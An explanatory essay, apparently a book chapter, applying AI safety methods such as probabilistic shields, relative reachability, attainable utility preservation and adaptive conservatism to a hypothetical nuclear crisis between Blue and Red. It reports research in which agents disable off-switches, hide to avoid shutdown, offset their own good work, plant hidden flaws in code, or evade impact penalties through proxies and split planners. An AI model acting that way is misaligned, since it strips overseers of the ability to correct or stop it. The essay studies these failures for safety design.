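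Suppose Red becomes alarmed while Blue has its missiles on alert and its forces deployed forward. Red's expected loss from waiting is then 72. If Blue can take the missiles off alert within hours, it should do that first, because that cuts Red's expected loss to 48. Blue would also have to suspend the order that would put them back on alert, then spend a week bringing its forces home. Schelling's difficulty remains, because whichever side relaxes first is briefly at a disadvantage.

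### Accepting a small risk

Planning for the worst case treats an unlikely warning the same as a probable one. Könighofer and colleagues show the drawback with a simulated delivery drone that the wind may blow into a building. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and it learned faster with them than with no shield.

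The tool by Pranger and Könighofer calculates the risk of each step, which is the probability of later reaching an unsafe situation even if the planner acts as safely as it can from then on. It blocks any step whose risk is above a chosen limit. Suppose Blue expects a 0.5% chance of a warning each day and accepts a risk of 5%. D with F would then be acceptable for ten days, over which the risk is 4.9%. If the strike forces need a week to withdraw, Blue would have to start withdrawing them after three days.

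This makes the filter much more useful, but it reintroduces the problem the filter was meant to solve. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the total risk over four steps should not exceed 10%. One available action carries a risk of 10%. The shield allows it at the first step, because the planner could act safely from then on. If the planner survives, the shield allows it again for the same reason. A planner that takes the risk all four times has a 34% chance of disaster, although every step complied with the limit. Similarly, if Blue got approval for nine separate ten-day deployments, the risk would add up to 36%.

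The obvious fix is to make past risk part of the situation, as a budget that each step uses up. Könighofer and colleagues warn that rules that account for past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) obtains a strict guarantee by adding information to the state, but only where the probabilities that govern safety are known. Blue could perhaps estimate the rate of false alarms from its own radar records, but it has no comparable data for estimating the chance that Red will become frightened.

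### An opponent who knows the filter

A probability of 0.5% a day makes sense for accidents, but it means little if someone can cause a warning on purpose. The worst-case method handles this better because it assumes that events go as badly as they can. Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a drone, assuming that a second drone was trying to collide with it. The shielded drone never collided, even while it was still learning. For the same reason, a third country that wanted a war could not push Blue into the forbidden posture by faking a warning, as long as Blue's model included that event.

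The guarantee covers only safety, so a hostile drone could presumably still block the delivery by hovering in front of the target. Red could also exploit Blue's filter by pretending to be frightened. If a few alarmed speeches led Blue to raise its estimate of *p* by slightly more than 0.10, the filter would rule out forward deployment and Blue's forces would be sent home. Blue could reduce the temptation by fixing the range for *p* before a crisis and refusing to revise it in response to speeches. But a range wide enough to cover real fright would rule out forward deployment from the start, and a narrower one would leave Blue exposed if the fright was real.

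Red could also exploit its knowledge of what the filter blocks. If Red knows that Blue will not disperse its bombers once the strike forces are forward, it knows the bombers are still on a few bases and may expect to lose less by striking first. In the example, Red loses 60 by striking first, whatever Blue's posture. If this knowledge cut that loss to 45 when Blue has A and F in place, Red would have reason to strike, because it loses 48 by waiting. The filter would then have classed a dangerous posture as safe. Blue therefore has to calculate Red's losses assuming that Red knows the filter, and then recompute the safe set.

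## Preserving options and penalising impact

Blue's filter works only once somebody has decided which postures to forbid. Some machine-learning researchers have looked for a rule that needs no such decision. It leaves every action open to the planner, but lowers the planner's score according to how much an action changes the world or what the planner can still achieve. The amount subtracted is called an impact measure. With a good enough measure, Blue's planner might avoid combining dispersal (D), missile alert (A) and forward deployment (F) because that posture would be hard for Blue to leave, and nobody would have to model Red.

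### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were worried about goals that are harmless until the system pursuing them becomes powerful. A strong enough AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet. Its designers could forbid that, and then forbid the next bad method, but the list would have to grow with the AI's abilities. They proposed changing what the AI maximises:

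*U* = *u* − μ*R*

Here *u* is the AI's score on its goal, *R* is the size of its impact, and μ is the weight the designers give to impact.

Measuring *R* requires a baseline course of events to compare with. Armstrong and Levinstein used the world in which nobody had managed to switch the AI on. They would pick millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and ask how much switching on the AI changes their probabilities. The facts need not matter in themselves, since the idea is that an AI could hardly gain much power without disturbing some of them.

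### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by which situations an agent can still get to. The reachability of a situation *y* from a situation *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. (If chance affects the route, it is the best expected value.) With γ at 0.9, a situation one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and one seven steps away has 0.48. With γ at 1, every situation that the agent can ever reach scores 1.

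The simplest penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline. But after one irreversible act this penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability looks at every possible situation and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

impact = average over all *y* of max(*R*(baseline; *y*) − *R*(now; *y*), 0)

In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it where the agent could still move it. The agent could not restore the exact starting position either way, so the simple penalty was the same for both routes. The agent took the shortest route under that penalty and the longer one under relative reachability.

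Blue can eventually undo all three of its steps, so with the discount γ at 1 the full posture would carry no penalty. A planner that only has to keep its steps reversible can therefore recommend D, A and F together. Setting γ below 1 penalises at least the slow reversals.

### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Main fault |
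| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The situation when it began | It may obstruct changes that others make |
| Inaction | The situation if it had never acted | It may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The situation if it had skipped only its latest action | It may miss delayed effects |

They tested the first fault in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner. An agent using the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because eating it would have changed that state. A military planner with this baseline would have a reason to obstruct Red's mobilisation, which is also a change from the starting state. Sabotage or an attack might be the quickest way to do so, so the baseline could encourage what Blue wants to prevent.

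With the inaction baseline, an agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty. Researchers call this offsetting. A planner that earned its reward by arranging a ceasefire would similarly have a reason to let the ceasefire collapse afterwards.

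The stepwise baseline removes both incentives, and relative reachability worked well with it in all three of the paper's main tests. But some offsetting is useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent once for opening the door, and the agent gains nothing by closing it.

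Blue has the same problem after a crisis. The planner is penalised for the alert only when it begins, so it receives no further penalty for keeping the missiles ready and no credit for standing them down. The older inaction baseline would penalise the alert every day it lasted, which is closer to what Blue wants. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline separates good offsetting from bad.

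### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable situations with achievable goals. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it is not supposed to pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could pursue each of them afterwards, and compares that with doing nothing (∅) for one step:

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = sum over all auxiliary goals *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

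*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to score on goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The full rule also divides the penalty by a scale, so that it does not depend on the units in which the designers score the goals:

SCALE(*s*) = sum over all auxiliary goals *i* of *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

new reward = ordinary reward − λ × PENALTY ÷ SCALE

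The weight λ has the same role as μ. Turner and colleagues intended this method, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), for designers who know they may have specified the wrong goal. An agent that stays able to achieve many goals can probably still achieve the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP penalises gains as well, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the right goal. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that its designers are about to switch off. If the agent hides, it can pursue almost every goal better than if it does nothing and gets switched off, so a penalty on losses would be zero, but a penalty on all changes would be large.

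### The gridworld tests of 2019

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. Each had one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner for good
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing about
- Correction: disabling an off-switch
- Offset: saving a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person

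In each trial, the learning agent trained for 6,000 episodes with 30 randomly drawn auxiliary goals. The researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials. They gave most variants a perfect model of their world, so that a failure would come from the rule rather than poor learning.

| Variant | Failed in |
| --- | --- |
| AUP, with a model | None |
| AUP, without a model | Correction |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Correction |
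| AUP, starting-state baseline | Correction, Interference |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Offset |
| Relative reachability (losses only, inaction baseline) | Correction, Offset |
| No penalty | Options, Damage, Correction |

Relative reachability failed because of its baseline and because it penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with their baseline and penalty rule instead. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed part of this in a later version of their paper. With an inaction baseline, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the off-switch, while one penalised for any change did not. With a starting-state baseline, the agent left the off-switch alone in Krakovna's runs but not in Turner's.

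Surprisingly, just five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agents from causing side effects, apparently because a damaging action makes many goals harder to achieve at once.

These worlds were tiny, but Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that AUP also worked in larger environments built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules. Turner adds that he has no method that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power. In both sets of tests, the world's rules did not depend on what anyone believed about the agent.

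### What Blue's three steps cost

Suppose Blue's planner has one auxiliary goal, standing all its forces down. Undoing D or A takes one day, undoing F takes seven, and Blue undoes them one at a time. The value of being able to stand down is 0.9 to the power of the number of days needed, so it is 1 when Blue's forces are at rest.

If F comes first, the value falls from 1 to 0.9⁷, or 0.48, a loss of 0.52. D then brings the total to eight days and lowers the value by another 0.05. A, the step that gives Red a reason to strike, brings the total to nine days and lowers the value by 0.04, so the planner's penalty for it is the smallest of the three.

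| Order | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F, D, A | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| D, F, A | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| D, A, F | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The total penalty is the same in any order because it depends only on where Blue ends up. In four of the six orders, the last step is D or A and has a penalty of 0.04. The last step has a large penalty only when it is F, because bringing the forces home takes a week. Red's fear does not affect any of these penalties.

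One advantage of a total that ignores the order of steps is that a planner cannot lower it by rearranging them. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field by Naiff and Goel (2023), describes a step-by-step penalty designed to have this property. But Blue needs the total to rise sharply when the posture becomes unstable, and here it rises only from 0.57, with A and F in place, to 0.61.

These sums simplify AUP by leaving out its scaling and a one-day discount. The discount applies equally to acting and to doing nothing, since either uses up a day. With scaling, the penalty for D or A is 0.10 each, no matter when Blue takes it, and the penalty for F is 0.52, for a total of 0.72. The last step then carries the same penalty as it would on a quiet day.

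### Adding Red to the auxiliary goals

The obvious fix is to give the planner a second auxiliary goal, Red's ability to wait safely. Its value is 1 while Red expects to lose less by waiting than by striking first, and 0 otherwise. The value stays at 1 after Blue takes any one or two steps, then drops to 0 when Blue completes the full posture. In the order F, D, A, this raises the penalty for the last step from 0.04 to 1.04. If F comes last, its penalty is 1.42.

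This works, but to calculate it Blue needs the same estimates of Red's fear (*p*) and losses that a state constraint needs. If Blue underestimates *p* by 0.06, the extra penalty disappears.

The 30 random goals would not solve this problem, because a planner whose model covers only Blue's forces would not predict an attack by Red. If it did, almost every goal would become harder to achieve in the forecast, and the penalty for the last step would be large.

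Other researchers have brought other people's interests into the calculation in a more general way. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, point out that earlier measures consider only the agent's own future abilities. They add a reward for how well others can do after the agent has finished:

added reward = α × sum over *V* of P(*V*) × *V*(final situation)

Each *V* is one possible description of what someone else values, P(*V*) is its probability, and α sets how much weight the agent gives to others' values. One variant uses the worst case instead of the average, and another counts only losses relative to the start.

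The choice between the average and the worst case matters a great deal for Blue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Red is as frightened as in the filter example and so cannot wait safely with D and F in place. The average value of Red's ability to wait is then 0.9, so the planner loses only 0.1, which a modest military benefit could outweigh. In the worst case, the value is 0 and the planner loses 1.

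### Whose options count

A staff officer who says "keep our options open" usually means Blue's options, and putting missiles on alert adds to them. Suppose the auxiliary goal is being able to launch within minutes. Without the alert, Blue is a day away from that ability and the value is 0.9. The alert raises it to 1. A penalty that counts only losses in value therefore does not penalise the alert. Worse, it penalises Blue for ending the alert, because Blue then gives up the ability to launch quickly.

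AUP penalises both going on alert and standing down, whichever of the two goals Blue uses. If the goal is standing down, sending forces forward incurs a penalty of 0.52, and bringing them home over seven days adds another 0.52, because regaining an ability is also a change. Scaling divides the penalty by what Blue could achieve by doing nothing, which is low while the forces are forward, so it raises the total penalty for the withdrawal to 0.78. The safety penalty could therefore discourage a planner in the full posture from leaving it.

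Blue could treat the goals differently, penalising losses in its ability to stand down and gains in its ability to launch quickly. The formula allows this, but somebody then has to decide which abilities are dangerous. That requires a theory of what frightens Red, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Red's options can shrink while Blue's grow. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to increase one person's influence over what happens next, in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. The assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. An office scheduler might similarly reduce other employees' influence by booking all the good meeting rooms for one manager. Yang and colleagues argue that AUP and relative reachability can miss such losses, because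 a situation may still be reachable when the bystander can no longer affect whether it happens. Red is in a similar position if it can stay at peace only as long as Blue allows it.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to care for a weaker party, also criticises AUP for protecting the agent's own options. It proposes first setting a limit on harm to the other party, then letting the agent pursue its goal within that limit. For Blue, this would turn the penalty back into a state constraint.

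The most important options to preserve may be those of the people in charge of the planner. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) aims to preserve a supervisor's ability to intervene as a group of AI agents learns and changes. In the paper's example, a supervisor closes a delivery region by refusing to issue new routes to it. Later, one agent learns to keep old routes and another learns to repair broken communication links. Each acts within its permissions, but together they keep sending vehicles into the region, so the supervisor can still withhold routes but can no longer close the region that way.

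Han and Boyle would therefore require the supervisor to have, after every change, at least one intervention that would keep the risk below a set ceiling while the useful service continues. Blue's leaders could fail this test without noticing. They can order the missiles off alert at any time, but if a standing order returns the missiles to alert at the next warning, the stand-down may last only an hour. Blue therefore has to check that the order still works, as well as that its leaders can give it.

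### When doing nothing is not neutral

AUP treats inaction as the safe choice. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment causes a crash. An agent driving the car is not penalised for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

A military planner is in a similar position while an opponent mobilises. Suppose Red's forces are gathering, and by next week Blue's ability to retaliate will be 0.8 if it disperses its bombers but 0.3 if it leaves them where they are (these numbers are invented). AUP would penalise dispersal by 0.5, the difference between dispersal and inaction. The penalty increases as the bombers' need for protection becomes more urgent. A loss-only measure would not penalise dispersal, so it does better here than it did with the missile alert.

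The usual reply is to compare each action with a sensible default policy, such as staying on the road, instead of with inaction. For Blue, the default could be the response that its standing plans prescribe for each level of warning. But the penalty would then not apply to anything in those plans, however dangerous, and in July 1914 the standing plans called for mobilisation. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe defaults for tasks that need continuous control an open problem. A default policy for a crisis would have to pass the same review as the planner.

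### Effects that come later

Comparing an action with inaction only one step ahead can miss nearly all of the action's effect. Turner and colleagues show this with the off-switch. Suppose the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now looks only slightly better than waiting. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. This is why the version of AUP without a model failed the Correction test.

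The remedy is for the planner to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for some time, and to compare the result with a simulation of doing nothing from the start. For Blue, the simulation would have to include the warning that might put its missiles on alert. In the filter example, the chance of a warning over ten days was 4.9%. At that probability, completing D with F would add only about 0.05 to the penalty for Red's lost ability to wait, whereas a worst-case filter blocks the pair.

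Lindner and colleagues object that assuming an agent does nothing after its first step makes some plans look absurd. The forecast would leave out whatever a jumping agent planned to do to land. It would also leave out the order to return from a three-day deployment, so the deployment would look permanent. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead. This would assess Blue's planner more fairly, but the planner could then lower its penalty by including a withdrawal that it later postpones.

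### Penalties that a large goal can outbid

A planner will still take a penalised action if it gains more than the penalty takes away. Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting the goal's score, so that the AI can easily get close to the maximum, while leaving the penalty unlimited. This would fail if a commander could add points for every extra target covered, so Blue would also have to prevent its own staff from overriding the limit.

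Even with a fixed goal, choosing the weight on the impact penalty is hard. One could start with a very high weight, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first reduction that gets the AI to act may already make it dangerous.

The example has such a jump. Suppose F is worth 5 points to the planner, D and A are worth 1 point each, and the penalty uses the simple sums without scaling. The full posture is then worth 7 points and has a penalty of 0.61 times the weight. At weights above about 11.4, every combination of steps has a penalty larger than its value, so the planner recommends nothing. Just below 11.4, it recommends all three steps. No weight makes it recommend just one or two, because once a plan includes F, adding D and A increases the penalty very little. AUP's scaling does allow a safe setting, where the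 planner recommends only D and A, but the weight must be between about 9.6 and 10.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. Several weaker AI reviewers score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default. After each decision, the weight changes as follows:

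new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise. The target is the violation rate the operators will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A violation raises the weight a lot, and each safe decision lowers it a little. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate is at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

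They tried it on 300 coding tasks, in which they had told the agent to hide a flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions, and on text adventure games with ethical choices. These were the violation rates in the coding tasks and in one of the games:

| Target | Coding tasks | Text game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 21.5% |

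This improves on setting the weight by hand. It also removes the need to compute how well the agent could pursue every auxiliary goal, which made the original AUP impractical for language models. However, at a 5% target the coding agent solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% without the penalty.

The method suits Blue badly, though. A 5% target allows one violation in twenty decisions, and for Blue a violation means giving Red a reason to start a nuclear war. The method also has to observe its failures, but Blue may never learn that Red came close to striking. With no recorded failures, the penalty weight falls after every decision. At the settings of the coding test (an η of 0.3 and a target of 5%), it falls by 0.015 each time, so a weight of 3 would reach zero after 200 such decisions. The planner would then enter its next crisis with no penalty. Overman and Bayati say that the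 method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and that it needs a default action known to be safe.

Blue could still use it for frequent, visible failures, such as orders that leave a base without fuel, and keep a fixed limit for the unstable posture. *POLAR* (2026), a system for checking what AI agents do with software tools, also produces both kinds of output. It works out how far each action in a sequence can be reversed, then returns a hard yes-or-no gate and a running total of what the sequence has lost.

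### Impact through somebody else

If a measure covers only what the agent can do, the agent can get round it by having someone else act. Naiff and Goel describe an agent that builds a second agent to gain power on its behalf, or persuades a person to act for it. Blue's planner could recommend asking an ally to send the ally's strike aircraft forward. The penalty would be zero because Blue's own forces would be as easy to stand down as before, but Red might be just as frightened as if the aircraft were Blue's.

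Splitting the work among several planners has the same effect. To show how low-impact AIs could do useful work, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes that the other is switched off. On that assumption the laser will miss, so neither AI expects to have any impact, but together they deflect the asteroid. If each of Blue's three commands had a planner that assumed the other two were idle, the planners would produce the full posture, just as the three commanders did.

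The best reply is to measure the world instead of the agent. Red becomes less able to wait safely whether the aircraft belong to Blue or to an ally, so a penalty on that loss would cover both, provided that a single calculation includes everyone's moves. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of facts, where it doesn't matter who caused a change. Naiff and Goel also warn that a powerful agent can keep all its own options open and still have a large impact. For example, a country with hundreds of spare airfields could keep its options open while badly frightening its neighbours.

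### Four questions for a planning staff

Most staffs will not compute attainable utilities during a crisis, but they could use a simpler test from Dennis Phua's commentary *AI and Military Decision-Making* (RSIS, June 2026). Phua worries that AI will deliver warnings faster than leaders can interpret them, and that a precaution taken in the meantime can become part of the crisis. Before acting on such a warning, leaders should ask whether the response is visible to others, whether they can reverse it if the assessment changes, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their options before they understand the situation.

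For Blue's three steps on a quiet day, the answers might be:

| Question | D | A | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can Red see it? | Yes | Perhaps not at once | Yes |
| Can Blue reverse it? | In a day | In a day | In a week |
| Does it create a commitment? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if an ally comes to rely on the forces |
| Does it narrow later options? | Yes, it rules out F | Not by itself | Yes, it rules out D |

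The last row assumes that Blue keeps to its safe set, which excludes any situation where D and F are both in place. The four questions show that F is the step that needs the most thought. They also cover visibility, which impact measures usually leave out. Visibility matters because an alert that Red cannot detect does not raise Red's fear, however long Blue takes to undo it.

However, a planner rewarded for low visibility would learn to prefer secret measures, like Russia's in July 1914. Red would probably be more alarmed to discover a hidden alert than to hear Blue announce one. So the staff should also ask what Red would conclude if it discovered a secret measure.

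Reversibility needs the same care. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 software tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility. In recorded runs, a guard built on these classes stopped the relevant action for approval in all 29 attacks that the researchers could attribute, while a simple rule that separated reading from writing caught 18. But their experiments showed that recovery depends on what somebody had saved beforehand and what had changed since. Blue can bring its aircraft home in a week, but that will not restore the original situation if Red has dispersed its forces in the meantime.

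As with approving orders, the staff has to ask the questions about the whole posture. D alone commits Blue to nothing, and Blue can reverse it in a day. When D is combined with A and F, Red can see most of the posture, and Blue needs nine days to undo it, which may be longer than Red will wait.

RSIS does not recommend delay in every case, since waiting may carry unacceptable risks of its own. So when the answers are bad, the step could be referred to someone with authority over all three commands instead of being blocked. That person could order the strike forces home before letting the bombers disperse. This takes a week, and if Blue cannot spare a week, it should have asked the fourth question before sending the forces forward.
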